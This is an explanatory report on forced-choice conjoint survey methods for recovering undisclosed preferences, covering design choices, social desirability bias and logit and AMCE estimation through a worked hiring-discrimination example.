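# Forced-choice conjoint methods for recovering undisclosed preferences

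## What the method measures and why direct questions can miss it

A forced-choice conjoint experiment is a survey method for estimating, from people's choices, how much each feature of an option influences them. Respondents must repeatedly pick one of two or more options, each with several features that the researcher varies at random. Market researchers have used the technique since the 1970s to forecast demand and develop products. Economists, sociologists and political scientists run versions of it, often under other names, and since 2025 researchers have applied it widely to language models. The method is especially attractive when people cannot or will not say what influences their choices, because they never have to answer a direct question about the feature at issue.

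### One choice and many choices

Suppose a recruiter must choose between two job applicants. Applicant A has ten years of experience, a bachelor's degree and no children. Applicant B has four years of experience, a master's degree and two children. Experience, degree and parenthood are *attributes*. Ten years and four years are *levels* of the experience attribute, and each complete applicant is a *profile*. A *choice task* is one round in which the recruiter sees a pair of profiles and picks one. The format is a *forced choice* because the recruiter cannot answer "neither", "equal" or "it depends".

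Suppose the recruiter picks A. If the recruiter adds up the value *v* of each level and takes the applicant with the higher total, the pick establishes one inequality:

$$[v(\text{10 years}) - v(\text{4 years})] + [v(\text{no children}) - v(\text{two children})] > v(\text{master's}) - v(\text{bachelor's})$$

The inequality holds for a recruiter who values experience and is indifferent to children, but also for one who is indifferent to experience and avoids hiring parents. A third recruiter might have clicked on the left-hand profile out of habit, in which case the inequality need not hold. *Using Conjoint Analysis to Detect Discrimination* (Caruso, Rahnev and Banaji, 2009) gives a simpler example with prices. If someone prefers a month in Paris for $5,000 to a month in Brussels for $2,000, they value Paris at least $3,000 more than Brussels, but the choice doesn't show how much more.

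If two applicants differ only in whether they are parents, the purpose of the question is obvious. A conjoint experiment hides that purpose by varying all the attributes at once over a series of choice tasks. For example, a researcher might run 1,000 tasks, each pairing a parent with a non-parent, with experience and degree drawn at random for both. The parents and non-parents are then equally experienced and equally qualified on average. If the non-parents are chosen 560 times, the difference is due to parenthood, since chance alone would seldom move the count more than about 30 from 500. The researcher can use the same choices to estimate the effects of experience and a degree, and so compare all three attributes on one scale. An *attribute weight*, or part-worth, is an attribute's contribution to the value of an option in a model fitted to such choices.

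Real experiments have far more possible profiles than anyone could see. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), showed American respondents pairs of hypothetical presidential candidates with eight attributes. Six attributes had six levels and two had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates, and each respondent saw twelve. The researchers therefore pool answers across people, so the results describe the group. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of social scientists, makes the same point about survey experiments in general. Estimating one person's weights takes much more data. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), gave each participant 100 choices because their simulations showed they needed about that many.

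### Why a preference goes undisclosed

If asked directly whether parenthood counts, the recruiter will probably say no. That answer can be false because the recruiter is hiding a preference or is unaware of having one. It can also be neither true nor false in any useful sense, if the recruiter has never formed a general view of parents as employees. The recruiter's choices might look the same in all three cases, so the cases are worth distinguishing from the start.

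Concealment is the best-documented reason that direct questions can miss a preference. Survey researchers use the term *social desirability bias* for systematic misreporting in the direction that others would approve of. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the gap between a person's true attitude and the answer they give when they expect others to judge that answer against a norm. The norm is the respondent's own estimate of what people in the relevant group think one ought to say. Bursztyn and colleagues name three motives for misreporting. A recruiter, for example, may fear a lawsuit, want the interviewer's good opinion, or want to keep believing that he or she is fair. A promise of anonymity helps with the first two motives but not the third, because respondents still know what they answered.

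Misreporting can be very large. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that check each person's answer against a record of what that person did, and in a study of Ugandan businesses 85% of the tax evaders denied evading. Honest taxpayers hardly ever reported evasion, which suggests a motive, because carelessness would produce errors in both directions. Social pressure also varies with the interview format. In a Norwegian experiment during the 2019 local elections, 4.2% of respondents interviewed by phone claimed a vote they had not cast, against 2.8% of those who answered online. The rate of denying a real vote was 0.3% in both groups. These comparisons require a record of behaviour. No such record exists for attitudes such as prejudice against mothers, so the size of the misreporting there can only be inferred.

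Bursztyn and colleagues also show how a hypothetical case can give respondents cover. Half the respondents read about Marie, an equity analyst who accepts three months in Singapore and leaves her children, aged two and four, with their father. The other half read about a father who does the same. Respondents rate how acceptable the decision is, and the researchers compare the two groups' answers, so no respondent has to compare mothers with fathers. A conjoint experiment adds further cover, because a respondent who picks a childless applicant can always cite the applicant's experience as the reason. Whether respondents use that cover is an empirical question, and Bursztyn and colleagues rate the evidence on vignettes as limited.

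People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain a choice by judging which causes would plausibly lead to it, not by observing how they made it. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop inspected a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and named the pair they thought was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, which would be concealment rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

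Another experiment in the same article, by Nisbett and Bellows, resembles a conjoint design. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job, in which the researchers had independently varied five factors, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Reported and actual influence correlated at 0.94 for intelligence, −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Outsiders who guessed how such factors would affect a judgement, without seeing the file, did about as well as the readers on all four. Each correlation rests on only five points, one per factor, so the low ones are rough. The agreement between readers and outsiders is more informative, since it suggests that both groups used the same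 common-sense theories.

Recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. Morris and colleagues had people choose between homes to rent, or between films, with nine attributes listed in a table, and then asked how much each attribute had mattered. For the average participant, the reported weights correlated with those estimated from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy were less accurate than the participants themselves. Morris and colleagues also criticize earlier studies for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes, when many people take shortcuts.

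These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. No label on the stockings drew attention to their position, whereas the home-seekers saw nine labelled rows and were told to notice how they were choosing. A conjoint task is much more like the home-seekers' task. So if a recruiter's account matches their choices on experience and degree but not on parenthood, the mismatch is better explained by something particular to parenthood than by a general lack of self-knowledge. The recruiter could still be either unaware of the preference or concealing it. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that in choices between people, respondents may prefer not to know their biases, or may know them and not disclose them.

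Some respondents may have no existing preference to disclose. A recruiter who has never thought about parents as a group may form a reaction only when two profiles appear on the screen. In the economics lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, Schilbach (2020) discusses Nisbett and Wilson's work alongside what Ariely and colleagues called "coherent arbitrariness" in 2003. An irrelevant number that people have just seen can influence their first valuation of something, while their later valuations keep a sensible order around the first. Such choices are orderly enough to yield attribute weights, but a different starting point might have yielded different weights. A forced choice can hide this problem because respondents with no preference must still pick a profile.

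### Stated, revealed and inferred preferences

The literature often uses opposite terms for the same thing. Caruso and colleagues asked 101 Bulgarian students to rate possible teammates for a trivia contest. The teammates differed in education, IQ, experience of the game and body weight. The students gave graded ratings, partly of pairs, so this was conjoint analysis without the forced choice. When asked directly, they rated body weight the least important of the four attributes, at 2.48 on a nine-point scale. In their ratings of teammates, it accounted for 25% to 28% of the variation in preference, about as much as IQ. Caruso and colleagues call the direct answer the stated preference and the result from the teammate ratings the revealed preference.

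Economists would call both of them stated preferences. In their usage, a preference is revealed when someone spends money or otherwise has to live with the result, so a choice between imaginary teammates still counts as stated. Hainmueller and colleagues follow this convention, calling conjoint studies "stated preference experiments" in the subtitle of their article. Many papers on language models instead use "revealed" as psychologists do, for any preference estimated from choices, hypothetical or not.

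To avoid the clash, this report uses the following terms. A *reported preference* is what an agent says about its own preferences or values when asked directly. An *inferred preference* is what a researcher estimates from an agent's choices in an experiment, whether or not those choices have consequences. A *consequential choice* is one whose outcome the chooser then gets or must carry out. Participants in the film study made consequential choices because they had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked, while the choices between homes that Morris and colleagues studied were hypothetical. This report keeps the established name *stated-revealed gap* for a disagreement between reported and inferred preferences. The *sensitive attribute* is the one on which the researcher suspects that respondents do not report their preference, such as body weight for the students or parenthood for the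 recruiter.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of inferring preferences from behaviour comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what consumers buy at given prices and incomes, without appeal to what they feel or say. But purchases involve only the goods and combinations of features that the market offers, so an analyst may be unable to separate the effects of features that always appear together.

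The word "conjoint" comes from mathematical psychology. *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) traces it to R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey, who in 1964 set out axioms of "conjoint measurement". The axioms specify when a ranking of whole combinations is consistent enough to justify putting separate numbers on the parts. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the approach to marketing in 1971. It spread quickly there because customers could judge imaginary cars or hotels on paper, without anyone having to build a prototype.

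In the same decade the economist Daniel McFadden developed the *random utility model*, which most economists still use for such data. In this model, each option has a value plus a random term, and a person chooses the option with the highest total. The random term allows the same person to choose differently in identical tasks, and the researcher estimates the weights from how often people choose each option. Economists and health researchers came to call a conjoint experiment in which respondents choose between options a *discrete-choice experiment*. Sociologists separately developed a similar tool, the *factorial survey*, in the 1970s.

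Political scientists began using the method widely only after the 2014 article by Hainmueller and colleagues, which criticised ordinary survey experiments for often changing several things together. One well-known study of attitudes to immigration changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin all at once, so respondents might have reacted to any of these or to the religion or schooling they imagined to go with them. Randomly varying each attribute independently removes that ambiguity for the attributes shown. Hainmueller and colleagues also showed that, with full randomisation, a researcher can estimate the average effect of changing an attribute without assuming a theory of how people decide. Computers made this randomisation easier. According to Bansak and colleagues, respondents in earlier decades commonly worked through dozens of printed profiles, whereas survey software can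 draw a new pair for every screen.

### Other indirect measures

List experiments are an alternative to conjoint experiments for recovering undisclosed preferences. A random half of the respondents hears a few harmless statements and says how many apply, without saying which. The other half hears the same list plus a sensitive item. In an American study described by EGAP, respondents counted the things that upset them, such as a higher petrol tax or the pay of professional athletes. The average count was 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 for the list that also included a black family moving in next door. The difference of 0.42 implies that 42% of respondents would be upset by the family moving in.

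A list experiment estimates the share of a group that holds one attitude, which a conjoint experiment does not give directly. It cannot show how much that attitude matters relative to other considerations. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, one on tax evasion and one on voting. In both, the list experiment was less accurate than a direct question. Confusion seems to have been the main problem. Some respondents misunderstood the task, and some gave a plausible number without counting.

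An implicit association test measures how quickly a respondent sorts words and pictures using two keys. In one round thin faces share a key with pleasant words, and in another overweight faces do. If the first round goes faster, the tester concludes that the respondent associates thinness more closely with good things. The score measures the strength of that association, but it is hard to say how much a given score would matter in practice. Partly for this reason, Caruso and colleagues used conjoint analysis. They found that their students in effect gave up about 11 IQ points to have a thin teammate, though they point out that this figure depends on the range of levels they chose to show. The gap between the preferences students reported and those inferred from their choices correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with scores on an implicit association test about body weight, so neither measure predicts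 the other well.

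## Designing the choice tasks

The choice of levels is one of several design decisions that affect a conjoint estimate. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether recruiters avoid hiring parents for an office job. One possible design has eight attributes:

| Attribute | Levels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Children | none; two | sensitive attribute |
| Experience since graduating | 2; 4; 7; 10 years | respectable reason for a choice |
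| Work-sample test | 60; 70; 80; 90 out of 100 | respectable reason |
| Degree | bachelor's; master's | respectable reason |
| Notice period | two weeks; one month; three months | minor reason |
| Age | 26; 35; 44 | stops recruiters guessing age from children |
| Evening overtime | available; not available | stops recruiters guessing availability from children |
| Hobby | choir; running; chess | camouflage |

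### Attributes, levels and random draws

The attributes should be ones that recruiters consider, at levels a real applicant could have. If test scores range from 60 to 90, they will determine many of the choices, while a range of 78 to 82 would let parenthood determine more of them. If a level rules an applicant out altogether, the choice gives no information about the recruiter's other preferences. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, asked employers who recruit at the University of Pennsylvania to rate hypothetical résumés, then tried to repeat the study at the University of Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh employers needed graduates in particular subjects and rejected a large share of the résumés for that reason alone, so the estimated effects were far too small.

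Software draws the level of each attribute independently, so any of 3,456 applicants can appear. The levels need not be equally likely. Kessler and colleagues chose candidates' names to suggest races roughly in proportion to the American population (65.7% white, for example), because a more even split might have revealed their interest in race. Uneven splits like this make estimates less precise. If a fifth of the applicants are parents instead of half, the researcher needs about 56% more profiles to estimate the effect of parenthood as precisely.

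Drawing each attribute independently can produce impossible applicants, such as a 26-year-old who graduated ten years ago. To avoid implausible combinations in an experiment on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded doctors and research scientists with less than two years of college. Such exclusions complicate the analysis. Suppose applicants can have two, four, seven or ten years of experience, and the researcher bars 26-year-olds from having seven or ten. The 26-year-olds then average 3 years and the older applicants 5.75, so a plain comparison of age groups would partly measure experience. The researcher has to compare the age groups at two and four years of experience only, and cannot learn how a more experienced 26-year-old would fare.

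Combinations that are merely unusual are better left in, because they separate attributes that normally go together. Bansak and colleagues point out that in 2006 Barack Obama's biography would have seemed an unlikely profile for the next president. In the hiring study, barring 26-year-olds with two children would be a particular mistake, since parents would then be older than non-parents on average.

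The order of the rows can also influence choices, since some people read the top of a table more carefully than the bottom. Researchers usually shuffle the rows once for each respondent and then keep that order, because a new order on every screen would be tiring. Which applicant appears on the left should also be random. A recruiter who always clicks on the left-hand profile then picks parents and non-parents equally often. This habit pulls the estimated effect of parenthood towards zero but can't create a false preference.

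Adding tasks costs less than recruiting more respondents. Hainmueller and colleagues gave each person in their immigration experiment only five pairs. Bansak and colleagues used 15, and they report that members of two online panels could complete 30 with no detectable loss of quality, though busy recruiters may have less patience. Pooling the tasks assumes that earlier ones don't affect later ones, which is false if a recruiter compares everyone with an outstanding first applicant. The researcher can check by comparing the estimates from the first task with those from later tasks. A sensitive attribute is a further reason to check, because a recruiter who overlooks the row about children on the first screen may notice it by the tenth.

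### Imperception and rationalisation

Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2018), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, propose two ways a conjoint design could free people to answer truthfully. With *imperception*, so many attributes change from screen to screen that recruiters don't notice their choices could violate a norm about parents, so they have no reason to be careful. With *rationalisation*, recruiters do notice, but choose as they like because another difference between the applicants justifies the choice.

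Both mechanisms rely on *filler attributes*, which the researcher includes to make the task realistic and to distract from the sensitive attribute. But imperception and rationalisation need different fillers. For imperception, what counts is the number of rows and how much they resemble the sensitive one. "Children: two" stands out in a list of qualifications and is less conspicuous next to an age and a hobby. For rationalisation, the fillers have to differ within the pair, and in the right direction. Suppose that every filler has two equally likely levels, one better than the other. The childless applicant is then strictly better on any given filler in a quarter of the pairs. With *k* such fillers, the chance that a recruiter who avoids parents has at least one excuse is

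$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k$$

or 25% with one filler, 68% with four and 90% with eight. Only fillers that a recruiter could respectably cite count towards *k*. Nobody can justify hiring someone because she runs and the other applicant sings in a choir, so the hobby row can help with imperception only.

More fillers, or stronger ones, leave fewer choices that depend on parenthood, and a long table may lead to *satisficing*, which means giving an acceptable answer with as little effort as possible. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) tested how many attributes people can handle when choosing between Senate candidates or hotel rooms. It found that the estimates were generally stable and satisficing increased only modestly when there were many attributes. The experiments first identified attributes that respondents saw as unrelated to the one of interest.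 Such attributes make good fillers because they lengthen the table without changing what people infer from the rest of it. In a pilot for the hiring study, the researcher could ask other recruiters to guess from each hobby whether the applicant has children, then drop any hobby that shifts the guesses.

A researcher can also hide the sensitive attribute by keeping it constant for each respondent, so that one recruiter sees only parents and another sees only non-parents. Walzenbach (2019), in *Hiding Sensitive Topics by Design?*, describes this as a rarely used design that researchers assume attracts less attention. The design rules out forced choice, because a choice between two parents can't show whether a recruiter prefers parents or non-parents. Recruiters would have to rate each applicant instead, and the researcher would compare ratings across recruiters, which is less precise than comparing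 one recruiter's ratings of both kinds of applicant.

Hiding a survey's purpose does not guarantee honest answers. Horiuchi and colleagues tested the two mechanisms together in a survey about athletic shoes. In *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, Dahl (2018) randomly assigned 7,059 respondents to three designs that differed in how noticeable the sensitive features were and how easily people could justify a choice. The designs changed what respondents thought the research was about, but Dahl found no detectable difference in their preferences. Perhaps those respondents had little to hide. A researcher should not give up much realism or precision to hide the purpose better without evidence that the topic requires it.

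### Forced choices, ratings and opt-outs

A forced choice resembles filling a single vacancy, and Bansak and colleagues suggest that it may make people think harder about trade-offs. But it measures only relative preference, since a recruiter who would hire both applicants and a recruiter who would hire neither must each pick one.

Forcing a choice hides indifference. Suppose 100 recruiters each see a pair of applicants who are equally good apart from parenthood. If 80 recruiters are indifferent and pick at random while 20 always avoid the parent, the non-parents win 60% of the time. The result is the same if all 100 recruiters lean slightly towards non-parents and choose them six times out of ten, though a mild, widespread bias is a different problem from a small group that refuses to hire parents. Showing everyone the same pair again later would help a little, but telling the cases apart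 would take a large sample, because about 60% of the recruiters would repeat their answer in the first case and 52% in the second. Indifferent recruiters might also use parenthood as a tie-breaker instead of picking at random, even though it would never sway them in a real decision.

Ratings avoid some of these problems. If recruiters score each applicant from 1 to 7, the 80 indifferent ones can give equal scores, and a recruiter who would reject everybody can give low ones. However, people use such scales differently, and a recruiter can also conceal a preference by giving equal scores. Horiuchi and colleagues used ratings because some of their respondents saw pairs that differed in only one attribute, and a forced choice would have made those respondents rely on that attribute even more. Choices and ratings produced similar patterns in Bansak and colleagues' experiment on Democratic candidates,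 which they say is common but not universal. Many researchers therefore collect both.

An opt-out can mean "neither" or "equally good". With a "neither" option, the researcher can estimate how many applicants a recruiter finds acceptable. Bansak and colleagues mention a study in which sizeable fractions of Americans chose to admit neither of two immigrants when allowed to. An "equally good" option identifies indifferent recruiters, but it's also the safest answer for a recruiter who avoids hiring parents and wants to hide it. One compromise is to require a choice and then ask whether the recruiter would have been content with either applicant. The follow-up question separates strong from weak choices, although recruiters can misreport there too. Researchers who test language models must also decide whether to permit neutral answers.

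### What recruiters infer from parenthood

Without the overtime row, a recruiter might read "two children" as "less available for overtime". The estimated effect of parenthood would then combine a dislike of hiring parents, even when they would do the same work, with a belief about how much work parents do. Bansak and colleagues call this *masking*, because the effect of an attribute in the table can include the effect of one that is missing. Masking is a reason to add attributes, but it has to be weighed against the risk of satisficing.

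To measure how much of the penalty for having children comes from recruiters' assumptions about overtime, the researcher could show the overtime row to a random half of the recruiters. The other half would see an uninformative row, so that both tables are equally long. If having children lowers an applicant's chance of selection by 8 percentage points without the overtime row and by 3 points with it, about 5 points would come from those assumptions.

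The other 3 points would not necessarily reflect taste. Recruiters might also expect parents to take more days off or refuse business trips, and rows for past absences and willingness to travel would test those assumptions. Some beliefs may favour parents, such as the belief that they are less likely to leave, so a row for intended length of stay could increase the estimated penalty. Recruiters may also doubt a parent who claims to be free every evening, in which case the overtime row removes only part of their belief about availability. The 8-point estimate is still useful because it describes the penalty parents face when their applications don't mention overtime.

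Another approach is to measure the belief itself. Kessler and colleagues asked employers to rate each résumé on how interested they were in hiring the candidate, assuming the candidate would accept, and on how likely the candidate was to accept an offer. Employers thought white women were less likely to accept than white men, a belief that could lead them to make women fewer offers even when they are equally interested in them. In the hiring study, recruiters could estimate how likely each applicant is to work late. A separate group of recruiters should do this, because the question might lead those choosing between applicants to think about parents and overtime.

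### When to ask the direct question

To measure a stated-revealed gap, the researcher also needs the recruiters' reported preference. If the researcher asks for it just before the choice tasks, recruiters will look out for parenthood and may try to choose consistently with their answer. Horiuchi and colleagues asked their direct questions about the environment in a survey one week earlier. They included questions about shoe brands and customer reviews, and presented the whole survey as being about buying shoes online. Using a separate survey required a second round of payments, and 10% of the 3,417 respondents did not return. With a longer interval, recruiters would be more likely to forget the question, but more of them would drop out and more might change their minds.

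Asking recruiters about a preference after the choice tasks keeps the question from influencing their choices, but the choices can then influence their answers. A recruiter might infer a preference from the applicants they have just picked and report it, making the gap between stated and revealed preferences look smaller. The gap would look larger if a recruiter realised what the study was about and denied the preference more firmly. Kessler and colleagues asked employers about diversity after the ratings, and over 90% said that they try to recruit more women and members of racial minorities. Having just rated 40 candidates whose names signalled gender and race, these employers may have guessed why they were being asked.

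The right timing therefore depends on what the researcher wants to compare. A survey before the choice tasks suits a general question, such as whether parenthood should count in hiring. A question about how much parenthood counted in the choices, like the one Morris and colleagues asked about homes and films, must come after them. A researcher who worries about either effect could randomly assign recruiters to one timing or the other and compare the answers.

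### Giving choices consequences

A recruiter loses nothing by answering a hypothetical question carelessly or untruthfully. Many economists who study discrimination therefore use *résumé audits*, in which they send fictitious applications to real employers and count the replies. Kessler and colleagues object that audits deceive employers and waste their time. They add that an employer may not reply to a strong candidate because the candidate seems unlikely to accept an offer.

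Kessler and colleagues developed incentivised résumé rating as an alternative to sending employers fictitious applications. Each of 72 employers rated 40 résumés that they knew to be hypothetical, which took a median of about 30 minutes. Their only reward was a packet of ten résumés from real students about to graduate, selected to fit the preferences implied by their ratings, so an employer who rated carelessly would get less suitable candidates. A full grade point, such as from 3.0 to 4.0, raised interest in hiring by 2.1 to 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, and an internship at a prestigious firm raised it by about as much as 0.41 grade points. On average, employers were neither more nor less interested in women and minority candidates, though there was some evidence that those hiring in science, engineering and mathematics discriminated against white women and minority men.

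The incentive to answer truthfully is weaker for sensitive attributes. Kessler and colleagues did not use preferences about race or gender when they matched employers with students, so an employer who preferred men would not have received more men's résumés by evaluating men more favorably. In the invitation, they told employers that an algorithm would use their evaluations to find candidates. Employers may have believed that this included their preferences about race and gender, which would have given them a reason to be truthful, but nobody measured that belief. A study of parenthood would have the same difficulty. The researcher would have to either select real applicants by family status, which is discriminatory and may be illegal, or match recruiters with applicants without using their preferences about parenthood. Even in the second case, the reward should make recruiters pay more attention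 to the profiles as a whole.

### Multiple testing and registration

An analysis of the hiring study compares each level of an attribute with a baseline level of the same attribute. The eight attributes have 23 levels, which makes 15 comparisons. At the conventional 5% threshold, a comparison with no true effect still has a 5% chance of appearing significant. If no attribute had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be

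$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

Repeating the analysis in four groups of recruiters would make 60 tests, and about three of them would produce false findings on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, a result would need a *p*-value below 0.0033. This makes false findings rare, but the researcher will miss more real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It allows a few false findings but limits their expected share of the accepted results. The researcher ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *i* at which the *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/15, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it.

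A researcher studying a single sensitive attribute can avoid most of the problem by registering the comparison between parents and non-parents as the main test before collecting data, and treating other comparisons as exploratory. The registration should also fix the response format, the number of tasks, the excluded combinations and the rules for discarding careless respondents. If the researcher expects recruiters to penalise mothers more than fathers, the design needs an attribute for gender and the registration should include a test of that difference.

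The registration also has to specify the exact statistic. Horiuchi and colleagues registered a comparison of ratios between effects as their main test, and it was not significant, but a comparison of differences between the same effects was. In hindsight, they considered both tests equally justifiable, but they acknowledged that the significant result could not count as confirmation because they had not registered that test.

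## Estimating preferences from the choices

Researchers analyse the choices in two standard ways. One fits a model of how recruiters decide and estimates a weight for each attribute. The other estimates how much an attribute changes an applicant's chance of selection, without a model of how recruiters decide. A simplified version of the hiring study shows how the two relate. It has three attributes with two equally likely levels each: two or ten years of experience, a bachelor's or a master's degree, and no children or two. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for ten years of experience rather than two, 0.5 for a master's and −0.4 for having children.

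### The random utility model

In a random utility model, the value of applicant A to a recruiter is

$$U_A = V_A + \varepsilon_A, \qquad V_A = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 0.4\,x_3$$

Here *x*₁ is 1 if A has ten years of experience and 0 if A has two, *x*₂ is 1 for a master's, and *x*₃ is 1 for a parent. *V* is the part of the value that the listed attributes explain. The random term *ε* covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a lapse of attention or a liking for choirs. The researcher treats these influences as random, but the recruiter may have good reasons for them.

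The recruiter picks A over B if *U*<sub>A</sub> is greater than *U*<sub>B</sub>. To turn this into a probability, the researcher has to assume a distribution for *ε*. The *logit model* assumes that each applicant's *ε* comes independently from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives its variance as π²/6μ², where μ is a scale parameter, so a larger μ means less noise. Centred at zero, the distribution puts the chance of a value below *ε* at

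$$F(\varepsilon) = \exp\left(-e^{-\mu\varepsilon}\right)$$

Write Δ for *V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>. For a given *ε*<sub>A</sub>, applicant A wins if *ε*<sub>B</sub> is below *ε*<sub>A</sub> + Δ, which has probability *F*(*ε*<sub>A</sub> + Δ). Averaging over the possible values of *ε*<sub>A</sub>, and substituting *z* for *e*<sup>−με</sup>, gives

$$P(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F(\varepsilon + \Delta)\,f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-z\left(1+e^{-\mu\Delta}\right)}\,dz = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu\Delta}}$$

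where *f* is the density that belongs to *F*. If the applicants have equal values, each wins half the time, and A's chance rises along an S-shaped curve as A's advantage grows.

A parent with ten years of experience and a bachelor's degree has a *V* of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The opponent, who has two years of experience, a master's degree and no children, has a *V* of 0.5. With μ set to 1, the parent wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>0.1</sup>), or 47.5% of the time.

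In practice, the researcher knows the choices and has to estimate the weights. As the lecture slides *Logit Model* show, the odds of choosing A are *e*<sup>Δ</sup>, so the logarithm of the odds is the difference in value. In pairs that differ only in parenthood, the parent is chosen 40.1% of the time, so the weight on parenthood is ln(0.401/0.599) = −0.4. Only one pair in eight differs only in parenthood. To use all the pairs, software searches for the weights that make the observed choices jointly most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

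### Scale and trade-off rates

μ can't be estimated from the choices because the formula contains only the product of μ and Δ. Doubling every weight and halving μ leaves every probability unchanged. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, therefore says that only the products of μ and the weights are identified, meaning that no amount of data could separate the two. Researchers usually set μ to 1, as above. Bierlaire also shows that every option becomes equally likely as μ approaches zero, because noise outweighs the attributes, and that the best option is always chosen as μ grows without limit.

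Because of this, the size of a single weight means little on its own. A second group of recruiters might have weights of 1.6, 1.0 and −0.8, twice those of the first. They might care twice as much about everything, or they might choose with half as much noise, for instance because they read the profiles more carefully. Comparing the −0.8 with the −0.4 therefore can't show that the second group is more biased against parents. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, part of a software manual, describes the coefficients as measured relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. With μ at 1, that standard deviation is about 1.28. Fixing it at 1 instead would change the first group's weights to 0.62, 0.39 and −0.31 but leave the predicted choices the same.

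The ratio of two weights does not depend on μ. Having children counts half as much as eight extra years of experience in both groups, since 0.4/0.8 and 0.8/1.6 are the same. If experience counts linearly, each year is worth 0.8/8 = 0.1, and parenthood costs

$$\frac{0.4}{0.1} = 4 \text{ years of experience}$$

A parent needs four more years of experience than an otherwise identical non-parent to have an even chance of being chosen over the non-parent. Those four years are a *trade-off rate*, as are the 11 IQ points that the students in Caruso and colleagues' study gave up for a thin teammate. When the rate is measured in money, economists call it *willingness to pay*.

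The linearity assumption can be badly wrong. The full hiring study has four levels of experience, so the researcher can estimate a separate weight for each. Suppose the weights were 0 for two years, 0.5 for four, 0.7 for seven and 0.8 for ten. Then a parent with four years would beat an otherwise identical non-parent with two years more than half the time, but a parent with ten years would beat a non-parent with four less than half the time. The parenthood penalty for these recruiters therefore cannot be expressed as a single number of years. Trade-off rates are also unstable when the attribute in the denominator hardly matters, because a small error in a weight near zero changes the ratio greatly.

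Heiss notes in the *Stata Journal* that the probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so anything that adds the same amount to both applicants' values cancels out. A recruiter's age therefore can't have its own weight in the model. It can enter only by changing the weight of an attribute, for example if older recruiters mind parenthood less.

### Marginal means and the AMCE

The alternative analysis counts how often recruiters choose parents and how often they choose non-parents. Suppose the cut-down study has 2,000 tasks. With levels drawn evenly, about a quarter of the pairs contain two parents, a quarter two non-parents, and half one of each. Averaging the logit probability over all combinations of experience and degree, we find that recruiters choose the parent in about 41% of the mixed pairs.

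| Pair | Tasks | Parents chosen | Non-parents chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parents | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Two non-parents | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| One of each | 1,000 | 410 | 590 |
| Total | 2,000 | 910 | 1,090 |

The recruiters choose 910 of the 2,000 parents they see, a share of 0.455, and 1,090 of the 2,000 non-parents, a share of 0.545. These shares are *marginal means*. In a forced choice between two profiles, the average over all profiles is always 0.5, so a marginal mean below 0.5 indicates that recruiters choose applicants with that level less often than average. The difference between the two shares, −0.09, estimates the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014.

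Their definition uses *potential outcomes*, meaning what a recruiter would do under each condition, including conditions that never occur. Let *Y*<sub>i</sub>(*c*, *r*, *b*) be 1 if recruiter *i* would choose an applicant with parental status *c* and other attributes *r* over an opponent *b*, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{AMCE} = E\left[\,Y_i(\text{parent}, r, b) - Y_i(\text{non-parent}, r, b)\,\right]$$

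The average covers all recruiters and all combinations of *r* and *b*, with each combination weighted by how likely it is. It measures how much recruiters' choices change, on average, when an applicant is given children and everything else about the applicant and the opponent stays the same.

Nobody can carry out that calculation, because no recruiter judges the same applicant in the same task both as a parent and as a non-parent. Randomisation solves the problem by giving parents and non-parents, on average, the same mix of other attributes, opponents and recruiters. The difference between the two observed shares is therefore an unbiased estimate of the AMCE, whether recruiters add up weights, apply a cut-off or look at only one row.

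Researchers usually get the same answer from a linear regression. The outcome is 1 for a chosen profile and 0 for a rejected one, and each level other than a baseline has an indicator variable. The coefficient on an indicator is the AMCE of that level against the baseline, and one regression covers all the attributes. In the cut-down study it would give, on average:

| Attribute | Weight | Wins in pairs that differ on it | AMCE |
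|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years' experience against two | 0.8 | 68% | 0.18 |
| Master's against bachelor's | 0.5 | 61% | 0.11 |
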